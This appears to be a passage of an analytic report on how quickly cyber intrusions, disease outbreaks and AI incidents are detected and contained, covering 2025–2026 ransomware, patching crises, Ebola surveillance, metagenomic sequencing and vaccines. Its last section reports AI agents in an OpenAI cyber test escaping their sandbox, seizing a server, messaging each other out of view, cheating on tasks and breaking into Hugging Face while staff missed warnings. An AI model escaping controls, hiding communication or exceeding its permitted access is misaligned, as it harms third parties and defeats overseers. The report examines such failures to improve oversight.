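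It is less clear how often attackers choose such times on purpose. Sophos, another security company, reported in 2025 that 83 percent of ransomware in its cases started outside the victim's working hours. But 76 percent of the hours in a week fall outside a 40-hour working week, so attacks started at random times would come close to the same figure. The defender needs people on duty at night whether or not attackers choose those hours deliberately.

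Once staff have recognised an attack, someone has to decide what to shut down. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, decisions such as taking a revenue-earning system offline or ordering emergency patches often depend on improvised approvals. In the US government, the approval process can also delay access to defensive tools. MeriTalk reported that Nick Polk, who oversees federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, told a conference that outdated compliance rules were keeping agencies from getting AI-based defences in time.

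Old equipment is harder to fix than a slow approval process. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), warned that a large company such as Google may be able to patch quickly, but that much of the world's technology is outdated, unsupported or short of staff to maintain it, according to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching is especially hard in power, water and transport because these services have to run continuously and their operators have few chances to test a change on old equipment before installing it. The paper proposes judging the security of such systems partly by the time from detection to containment. That measure would be useful, but it leaves out the time before detection, which for spies is most of the total.

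Borders slow down the police more than attackers. In 2013, a US presidential review group estimated that foreign requests for evidence took about ten months on average. Under European Union rules that took effect in August 2026, a service provider has to give data to investigators in another member state within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. These rules do not help when a server is in a country that refuses to cooperate.

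### CISA's capacity

CISA, the agency that warns American organisations of dangerous flaws and helps them respond, has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones. In the spring of 2026 the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million, but Congress has yet to decide. A lapse in funding had already forced the agency to send staff home, and in April it was recalling them, according to The CyberWire (2026).

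CISA may also be receiving less information. In ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes*, three election technology companies confirmed that firms in their industry had begun to share less of their sensitive information with the agency, partly because they feared it would be exposed or used against them. Although an agency with fewer staff can still work quickly on what it knows about, it cannot respond to an attack that nobody reports to it.

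None of this measures how much slower CISA has become, and private companies do most of the work of containing intrusions. Even so, a safety case written in 2024 that relied on CISA's help would need new evidence today.

### AI on both sides

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out a whole attack by themselves. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One imitates a company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. With a fixed computing budget, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, given a larger budget, had become the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

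These ranges had no defenders watching for the model or trying to lock it out, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. So the tests are good evidence that AI can link many steps of an attack, but they do not measure whether a response team would have caught the model.

The real cases from 2025 do not settle whether AI made attackers faster either. CrowdStrike credits AI with much of the acceleration in its figures, but Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Most intrusions that Mandiant investigated still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. CrowdStrike's figures establish that attackers became faster, but criminals who prepare their tools in advance would become faster with or without AI.

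By October 2026 there was more direct evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes a Reuters report that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft announcement that another attacker had used an AI tool against hundreds of organisations. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working attacks on a type of supermarket refrigeration system in 28 minutes for about $6. Attacks this cheap let one person target many victims at once, each of whom needs a response.

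Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. The start-up AISLE says its AI system found a flaw in software protecting communications with NASA spacecraft and helped fix it in four days, after human reviewers had missed it for three years. *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* notes that an attacker would already have needed some access to the system. Palo Alto Networks scanned its own products with AI models and published 26 vulnerability notices in May 2026, compared with fewer than five in a normal month. Some analysts think older scanning tools could have found the same kinds of flaws.

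Attackers can exploit a known flaw until the patch for it is installed. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in July, according to The CyberWire, and more than 1,400 in an October update, and every customer then has to install the fixes. The people who sort flaw reports are also struggling. The US National Vulnerability Database has stopped adding detail to entries from before March 2026, and the volume of reports has forced some programmes that take them to close, as the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than installing patches.

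### The October flaws

The most serious flaws of October 2026 were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, and could let an attacker take over the server. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004 but could not make one work. Two groups using AI later succeeded.

PHP's maintainers announced the flaws 18 hours before they planned to release the patch, so website owners could prepare to install it. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* recounts how this went wrong. More than 12 hours before the patch was due, someone accidentally released a video of the attack, and others used AI to work out how it was done. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early, which let attackers study what it changed. When the official patch arrived, it did not cover older versions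 of PHP, and volunteers had to help fix those.

Governments advised website owners to take their sites offline until they could patch them, and several European government sites went offline. Like holding back an AI agent's code for review, this gives defenders more time but interrupts some service. It works for a parish council's website, but shutting down a hospital's systems or a payment system may do more harm than leaving them online unpatched.

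Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Its chief executive said thousands of users had tried to exploit them up to ten hours before the official announcement, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that on the afternoon of 22 October, the security company Hunt.io thought the criminals it tracked had still not built a working tool, while Cloudflare's chief executive had heard anecdotal evidence of successful attacks. It is unclear how many attempts succeeded, so it is hard to say how much harm the rush to patch prevented.

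Other flaws came out in the same week, including a flaw of the highest possible severity in the development tool GitLab. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, argued that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. If he is right, counts of new flaws overstate the danger more than they overstate the work of handling them, because someone has to check each flaw before deciding that it can wait.

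### The November outages

Hurried patching can cause its own failures. On 17 November 2026, the NSA's classified internal network went down and the agency told many staff to stay away. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after the agency patched them for the PHP flaws, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA itself spoke of routine maintenance. The agency had joined others in urging everyone to patch immediately 27 days before the outage. Organisations test patches before installing them to avoid such failures, but the flaw stays open while they test.

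The NSA outage was one of seven major outages in six days, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*. Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026) reported that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suggested on television that organisations were breaking their own systems as they hurried to fix flaws that AI had found. Her guess is reasonable, but the explanations given for the other outages barely support it. Mother Jones found that week that only the NSA's outage had been explicitly and publicly tied to AI. Microsoft blamed an earlier upgrade to its network capacity, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware. The failure that grounded flights across the United States began when routine telecommunications maintenance overloaded old routers.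 Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reported that Clayton told Congress he had no indication that the events were related.

There may not have been much of a wave to explain. Rob Karas, a CISA official, said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's network outages with those of the preceding 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk (2026). His team compared the number of outages, so some of that week's could still have been unusually large.

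## Detecting and stopping outbreaks

A company that finds an intruder in its computer network can often consult logs of what the intruder did. A new disease usually leaves no record until someone falls ill, sees a doctor and gets the right test. Health workers then have to find everyone that person may have infected, and they often have no drug or vaccine that works.

### How a new disease comes to notice

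Outbreaks are often detected because a clinician notices something odd. On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, reported several patients with a pneumonia she could not explain. By then, the earliest patients that investigators later identified had been ill for more than two weeks. A disease has to be severe or strange enough for a doctor to notice it, and the doctor has to feel free to report it. A week after Zhang's report, police in Wuhan reprimanded another doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the same illness.

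Laboratories are another source of warnings, because many countries require them to report positive tests for certain diseases. Most of these tests look for one pathogen or a short list, so someone has to know what to look for. SecureBio's *Metagenomics*, from a non-profit that develops ways to detect pathogens, gives the example of a new strain of mpox. The outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain four months later, and the first validated PCR test for it came out in August 2024. (A PCR test copies and detects a chosen stretch of genetic material.)

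Officials can also watch for symptoms without knowing their cause. They count the people who arrive at emergency departments with fever and a cough, for example, and look for an unusual rise. But a few dozen cases of a new disease will not stand out in a bad flu season. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* models systems in which a signal from symptoms or wearable devices prompts laboratories to sequence samples to find the cause.

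Wastewater testing can reveal an outbreak before anyone sees a doctor. Brown University counts more than 3,000 monitoring sites in 58 countries. Lungfish (2026), an American research project, found measles in the wastewater of two states before doctors there had reported any cases. However, most wastewater programmes test only for pathogens on a set list.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In May 2026, investigators in the Democratic Republic of the Congo thought that the country's new Ebola outbreak had started three weeks before the government declared it. *WHO Declares Congo-Uganda Ebola Outbreak Global Emergency* (NewsGhana, 2026) gives the dates as then understood. A health worker in the city of Bunia fell ill on 24 April, and four health workers died within four days of each other before anyone identified the disease. On 15 May, the national laboratory confirmed that it was Bundibugyo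 virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus, and the government declared an outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 17 May. *What we know about the latest Ebola outbreak* (Stockwell, 2026) reports that Congo had 336 suspected cases by then, including 88 deaths.

In August, WHO said the outbreak had begun in February (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026). Detection had therefore taken between 11 and 15 weeks, not three. Genetic sequencing revealed the earlier start (Nibramich, *DRC*, 2026). Understandably, clinicians had mistaken some of the first cases for typhoid or for malaria, which is far more common than Ebola and looks similar at first, and laboratories had tested for the more common Ebola virus. This was Congo's 17th Ebola outbreak, so the country had more experience of the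 disease than any other.

Early estimates of detection time are often too short, because investigators count from the first case they know about and may later find an earlier one. A safety case that cites detection times from past outbreaks should use figures that investigators have revised after the event.

Late recognition also made it harder to find cases and contacts, according to Craig Spencer, a doctor who survived Ebola in 2014, quoted in WLRN's *World Health Organization declares Ebola outbreak in Congo a global health emergency* (2026). By 10 August, the outbreak had about 4,200 confirmed cases and more than 1,900 deaths, and was the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. Between 60 and 70 percent of new cases were people contact tracers had not been monitoring.

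The same virus did much less damage where health workers found it early. A hospital in Kampala admitted an infected traveller on 11 May, and Uganda confirmed the disease four days later. In August, WHO reported that countries had so far contained every case found outside the affected region without sustained spread. Two months later, Kenya and Nigeria had new cases, according to *Importation of Ebola cases to Kenya and Nigeria* (2026) by ECDC, the European Union's disease agency. ECDC considered the risk to Europe low.

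### Sequencing everything in a sample

Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, can identify the organisms in a sample without anyone choosing in advance which ones to look for. A laboratory extracts the genetic material from the sample, a machine reads millions or billions of short fragments of it, and software works out which organisms they came from. In principle, this can reveal a virus that nobody has seen before.

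The sample usually comes from a sewage treatment plant, where one sample can represent a whole city. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a network that has collected samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. Its results matched known rises and falls in COVID-19, influenza and another common respiratory virus. This is good evidence that the method can track familiar viruses once they are widespread, but early warning requires finding an unfamiliar virus while it is still rare.

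Most genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other organisms that do not matter here. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues found that viruses that infect people made up between 2.5 and 18 of every million fragments in the data they analysed. Nasal swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's detection project, estimated that if 1 percent of people caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus would account for about one fragment in 5,000 in a pool of 200 swabs, but only one in ten million in wastewater. But staff have to ask people for swabs in busy places, and they collect only about 30 an hour. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* therefore presents swabs as a complement to wastewater.

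Airports are another promising place to sample, because travellers carry new diseases between countries. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) recommends considering them as permanent monitoring sites. *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* simulates England and Wales and finds that testing aircraft wastewater could lead to earlier detection of a respiratory pathogen.

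### How deep to look, and what it costs

Depth is the number of fragments the machine reads. Grimm and colleagues count a virus as detected once 100 of its fragments have turned up, so the depth required is

100 ÷ the virus's share of all fragments

Estimates of a virus's share of the genetic fragments in wastewater combine data from earlier wastewater studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. In the study that was most sensitive to the COVID-19 virus, the virus made up about 2.4 fragments in ten million when 1 percent of people caught it in a week. At that share, finding 100 fragments of the virus would take about 420 million reads. In the least sensitive study, the share was about 600 times smaller, so finding 100 would take about 260 billion reads.

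The costs vary just as widely. These are Grimm and colleagues' estimates for one site for one year:

| Type of virus and method | Detection before 1% are infected | Detection before 0.01% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
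| Like the COVID-19 virus, with enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheap to detect because it spreads through faeces. Enrichment uses molecular probes to pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. It makes early detection affordable, but only for viruses that resemble the chosen ones, which in this case were about 40 respiratory viruses. Grimm and colleagues warn that it may make the system less sensitive to unexpected viruses. A safety case about an unknown pathogen should therefore use the figures for sequencing without enrichment.

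Influenza is even harder to find in sewage. In April 2025, NAO, as the observatory was then known, estimated that it would take three runs of a large sequencing machine every week to flag a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2 percent of people in the monitored areas had caught it. In an area with 13 million people, that is 260,000 infections. At a list price of about $16,000 per run, the consumables alone would cost $2.5 million a year.

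The observatory also estimated in 2025, with a lot of uncertainty, that about $10 million a year could pay for a system that detects a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it. Going from one in 1,000 to one in ten takes another 20 days if infections double every three days, or about 46 days if they double every week. That is long enough for a prepared government to act. The estimate applies only to the places the system monitors, though, and a virus that starts elsewhere could be much more common where it started by the time it reaches a monitored place.

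A national system would cost more. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposed that the US government spend up to $100 million a year building one.

### From a suspicious sequence to a confirmed threat

Software flags a sequence if it matches a dangerous virus, shows signs of genetic engineering or becomes more common from week to week. Researchers are also developing ways to flag sequences solely because they are new to a place. By 2025, the observatory had flagged three engineered sequences in real samples. All three came from a common laboratory tool and were probably harmless contamination.

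People then have to review the flags, and more sequencing produces more flags. In March 2026, SecureBio reported that it had risked getting more flags than its human reviewers could handle, so AI models now do the initial review.

A confirmed sequence does not show who is infected or how ill they will become. Someone has to collect more samples, develop a test, find patients and persuade officials that the threat is real. These steps count towards detection time, because few health ministers would close schools based only on a genetic fragment found in sewage, but they are easy to leave out of an estimate.

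SecureBio's process took 14 days from collecting a sample to producing a usable result. In August 2026, SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut this to three days, expand swab collection to three more cities and increase the volume of sequencing. It plans to save most of the time through better transport, automated laboratory work and faster data processing. Acting 11 days sooner would mean responding to an outbreak about 13 times smaller if infections double every three days, or about three times smaller if they double every seven. SecureBio has not yet shown that it can reach three days, and it says a system to protect a whole country would need much more money.

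### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, a group of public health specialists proposed that health services should aim to detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. The actions are to start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, treat patients and control infection in hospitals, begin protective measures in the community, inform the public, and set up coordination.

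An outbreak that meets the whole 7-1-7 target has at most 15 days to grow before the early response is in place. Starting from one case and doubling every three days, it would reach 32 cases in that time, few enough for most health services to trace. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examined how often the target was met in 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

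| Step | Target | Median time | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| All three steps | | | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The medians are encouraging, but the slowest detection took 157 days. Health services did best with viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, where six of 11 outbreaks met the whole target. None of the 10 outbreaks of measles, polio or yellow fever met the whole target, although vaccines exist for all three.

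Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had delayed them. The most common obstacle to detection (12 of 41) was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The most common obstacle to notification was that whoever found the outbreak failed to tell the right authority. Most responses began within a day, but officials then ran short of money, waited for laboratory results, or lacked drugs, vaccines and protective equipment. Nigeria cut its median response time from six days to two by setting up a fund that could pay for early investigations quickly.

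Fixing these mundane problems may save more time than advanced technology would. Some are also missing from the Joint External Evaluation, a standard review of a country's preparedness. It has no item for 40 of the 291 obstacles and aids that officials named, such as armed conflict, missing mobile coverage and public distrust.

The five countries chose which events to review and assessed their own performance, so the percentages may not apply to other events or countries. The percentages also depend on good records. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025, but only 58 percent had complete data for all three steps.

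A more basic limit for a safety case is that the last seven days of the 7-1-7 target end when the response is in place, even if the outbreak is still growing. A country can therefore meet the target and still lose control of the disease.

### Reporting to the rest of the world

Governments also have a legal duty to warn other countries. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, a government should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For others, officials must notify WHO if they judge that at least two of four conditions hold: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it.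 If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks about it, the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

A country can notify WHO of an outbreak without telling the public. *Uganda reports Marburg outbreak to WHO* (Robles, 2026) cites a STAT report that Uganda formally notified WHO of at least one case of Marburg virus disease on 30 June 2026 without having announced it at home.

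Neither deadline helps if the government does not know about an outbreak. A government can also delay reporting by taking its time to conclude that an event is serious, and it may have good economic reasons to do so. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa lost much of its tourist season, and other governments could conclude that prompt reporting would hurt their own economies.

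The regulations are meant to reduce this cost. A country that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade has to give its reasons. WHO advised against border closures when it declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026. But WHO cannot punish a country that closes its borders anyway, or one that reports late. Compensating countries that report early would address the incentive to delay reporting more directly. Until something like that exists, a safety case should not assume that other countries will hear of an outbreak within the legal deadlines.

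### Isolation, equipment and clean air

The oldest way to stop an outbreak is to isolate infected people and to find and monitor their contacts. In 2003, this ended the first SARS epidemic after about 8,000 cases, without a vaccine. It worked partly because people with SARS rarely infected others before they were clearly ill. People with COVID-19 often did, so tracers had to reach contacts before symptoms appeared.

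If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks only when measures prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of infections. When R is 1.5, they have to prevent more than a third, and when R is 3, more than two-thirds. Ebola allows tracers more time than COVID-19 because it spreads through bodily fluids and patients are rarely infectious before they have symptoms. But tracers also need to be able to move around safely. In Congo in 2026, fighting disrupted their visits, and some people on their lists fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them.

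Protective equipment works against a wide range of pathogens, including unknown ones. For a disease that spreads through the air, the important item is a respirator, a mask that seals to the face and filters out most particles. Respirators can protect people from the first day of an outbreak, but only if people already have them. In March 2020, the US government's stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought the country might need in a severe pandemic, and factories could not make up the difference in time. WLRN reported that during the 2026 Ebola outbreak, Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa's public health agency, said that Africa lacked the manufacturing for protective equipment.

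Cleaning the air also works against unknown pathogens, without anyone having to wear anything. Ventilation brings in fresh air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate microbes. In a room where the air mixes well, going from one air change an hour to five would cut the amount of virus in the air by about 80 percent, because the amount is roughly inversely proportional to the rate of air changes. This would help less when two people talk face to face. The building's owner also has to install the equipment before the outbreak. Lamps that use far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, have done well in laboratory tests, but few buildings have them and researchers are still studying the effects of long exposure.

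Measures that are too weak to stop an outbreak alone can stop it together. Suppose R, the average number of people each case infects, is 3, respirators prevent half of all infections, and cleaner air prevents 40 percent of the rest. R then falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. But multiplying the effects this way assumes that the measures are independent, as it does with alarms in a chemical plant. If people wear respirators in the same offices that have clean air, and mostly infect each other at home, the two measures will prevent many of the same infections and R may stay above 1.

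### Vaccines and the 100 Days Mission

COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than those for any earlier new disease, but they still took most of a year.

| Event | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Large trials of Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines begin | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
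| Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |

Designing the vaccines took very little of this time. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genome. It then had to make a batch, check its quality and get permission to inject people. Small trials to test safety and choose a dose took up most of the next four months.

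The large trials took more than three months because researchers had to wait for participants to catch the disease, which happens faster when the epidemic is worse. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. Participants received two doses three weeks apart, and the main result counted only infections from a week after the second dose onwards, so nobody could contribute evidence in the first four weeks. The US regulator then wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of the participants.

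Companies then had to manufacture the vaccines, although they had saved time by starting production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Rich countries bought most of the early supply. At the end of 2021, more than a year after Britain authorised a vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to cut the time to an authorised vaccine from 326 days to 100. The G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission in 2021 and extended it to tests and treatments, and the G20 endorsed it later that year, according to Devex. CEPI plans to do much of the work before an outbreak. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each family of dangerous viruses and take them through early trials, and trial sites and factories would be ready. Regulators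 would authorise emergency use on less evidence than they had in 2020, so they would have to accept a greater chance of missing a rare side effect.

Two outbreaks in Uganda show how preparation can speed up vaccination. In 2022, the first doses of a trial vaccine arrived 79 days after the government declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola. By then the outbreak was nearly over. When the virus returned in January 2025, doses were already in the country, and vaccination began within four days.

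There was no such preparation for Bundibugyo virus. Kaseya said in May that the most promising vaccine had been tested only in monkeys, in which it was about 50 percent effective. On 11 August, 88 days after the laboratory confirmed the virus, there was still no approved vaccine or treatment. In IPPS's *Accelerating Action for Pandemic Preparedness in 2026* (2026), CEPI and other organisations acknowledged that no vaccines, drugs or tests had been ready to deploy.

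The 100 Days Mission was in difficulty before the outbreak. A January 2026 report by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors progress, found that the 100-day target was not yet achievable in many areas, according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026) adds that research funding had fallen for most pathogens and that most candidate products had stalled at the first stage of human trials. The secretariat will operate only until March 2027, according to the research funders' network GloPID-R (2026).

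Even a vaccine developed within 100 days would arrive long after an outbreak began. The 100 days start when scientists identify the threat, so they exclude any earlier spread, such as the 11 to 15 weeks for which Ebola went undetected in Congo. They end when a vaccine is authorised, and vaccinating the population takes longer. By 20 April 2020, 100 days after the COVID-19 genome was published, the first wave had already spread through much of Europe. A vaccine that week would have saved many lives later in the pandemic, but other measures would still have had to slow the first wave.

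### Delay, Detect, Defend

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of SecureBio, draws a stronger conclusion from this gap, arguing that early warning and fast vaccines would not be enough against a deliberate attack. He predicts that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people will have access to the information needed to start a pandemic by themselves. He therefore recommends delaying the spread of that ability, reliably detecting any new pandemic, and having defences in place that prevent nearly all infections.

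One reason he gives is how fast a deliberate pandemic could spread. A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, but an attacker could start one at several airports at once. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Esvelt pointed out that Omicron infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. A pandemic that started in many places would spread faster still, so a vaccine that took 100 days would come much too late.

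Esvelt also worries that if the people who run power stations, water systems, food supply, police and hospitals fall ill or stay at home out of fear, many others could die for lack of those services. He therefore wants governments to give essential workers respirators good enough for them to trust, and to install germicidal lights in buildings. The goal is to keep these services running while eliminating the virus. With early warning, people would know when to put the equipment on, but the warning would achieve little if they had none.

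This conclusion also holds for outbreaks that nobody caused deliberately. Suppose a detection system gives a government an extra ten days' warning of a disease that doubles every three days. If every hospital and power station already has respirators, workers can start wearing them ten days earlier, when there are about a tenth as many infections. Without that stockpile, the government can order respirators that will arrive after the first wave, or shut down much of the economy. Israel's response to polio in 2013 shows the benefit of having a countermeasure ready. Routine tests found the virus in sewage in the south, and a mass vaccination campaign followed. No child was paralysed, but Israel had an effective vaccine and most children had already received one form of it.

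Critics can dispute the prediction about attackers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even states with large budgets struggled to build biological weapons, because written information cannot replace practical skill and a well-run team. If she is right, the number of people who could cause a pandemic will grow more slowly than the number who can read about how to do it. Esvelt's timetable would then be too short, and spending on training health workers and investigating outbreaks early might do more good than buying millions of respirators. There would still be a case for some stockpile, since respirators also protect against natural pandemics.

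Most European countries and American states had only moderate restrictions during the Omicron winter, partly because many people had already been vaccinated or infected. A government facing a much deadlier virus would do more, and people would take more care without being told. The Omicron comparison therefore understates the available time, but probably not by enough to make 100 days comfortable.

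Supporters of fast vaccines can also reply that nobody can wear a respirator forever. Protective equipment and clean air slow a pandemic, and a vaccine would let people stop relying on them. This is a good reason to fund vaccines as well as these protections, and it is consistent with Esvelt's point that vaccines cannot be the first line of defence.

The harder questions about his plan are practical. A respirator protects a nurse at work, but she may catch the disease from her children at home. Reusable respirators cost around $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. Powered models, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask and are easier to wear all day, cost hundreds of dollars or more and could bring the total above $20 billion. Workers would need training, and somebody would have to replace filters and batteries for decades in which there might be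 no pandemic. It is also uncertain whether people would put on respirators because a genetic sequence had been detected in sewage, before anyone they knew had fallen ill. Governments could test this cheaply with exercises in a few hospitals and power stations before buying equipment for all essential workers.

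## How fast AI agents' break-ins were noticed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. A company in OpenAI's position runs the agents on its own computers, can record every step they take, and can switch them off, so it ought to notice trouble sooner than a health ministry facing a new disease.

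Most public information about OpenAI's side comes from a technical report it published on 26 August. The report is a company's account of its own failure, so it needs careful reading, but it gives the time of many events to the minute and includes several that reflect badly on OpenAI.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They also left each other messages on an internal server meant only to supply them with software.

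### From the first sighting to the last shutdown

The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | −46 | Agents get around the controls and reach the internet. At about this time, an internal team sees some of this access and an agent using the message board |
| 26 June | −15 | Agents gain administrator control of the software server |
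| 27 June | −14 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | −6 | Another alert follows an outage. Staff find the compromise and take the server offline |
| 7 July | −4 | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | −3 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | 0 to 2 | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
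| 19 July | 8 | OpenAI gets its next alert and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 29 July | 18 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

OpenAI's detection time depends on which event is treated as the harmful one. It was nine days if that event was the break-in at Hugging Face. If it was the agents' escape onto the internet in May, some staff noticed almost at once, but OpenAI did not understand how far the agents had gone until 55 days later.

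Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, and judges its monitoring inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses more on the warnings that staff received and did not act on. Both criticisms are fair, but they call for different remedies. Better monitoring would have helped between 8 and 19 July, when OpenAI had no alerts, but much less in May and June, when staff already had evidence that the agents were getting past their controls.

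### Warnings that staff did not act on

OpenAI describes no response to what the internal team saw in late May. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The May sighting may not count as detection, because the information had not reached the people who could act on it.

On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages through the software server and using it to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not explain this advice. One likely reason is that a cyber test is supposed to produce attacks, so an alarm during the test can look like a sign that the test is working.

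It was still a poor decision, because letting agents break into another company is far worse than stopping a test needlessly, which wastes some computing time and annoys the researchers. Parag and colleagues' rule for epidemics applies here too. If a break-in would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, staff should stop the run once they think there is a 1 percent chance of a break-in.

Staff acted quickly on 5 July. They opened an incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline, and had a rebuilt one running less than five and a half hours later. They also blocked the flaws the agents had used, removed a shared login from new work, and told the server software's maker about the problem. But they treated the incident mainly as a fault in the server. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July with models that had already learned to look for a way out, and agents were back on the internet within 47 hours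 of the rebuilt server going online. The response had not really ended, just as it would not end with patching an infected machine while the intruder was still in the network.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, apparently using software built for security research. This was arguably another warning for OpenAI, which had known for 11 days that agents in one of its own security tests had taken over a server. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Many organisations were running such agents, and the staff who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the tests, so the connection may have been less obvious then than it looks now.

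### What OpenAI's monitors missed

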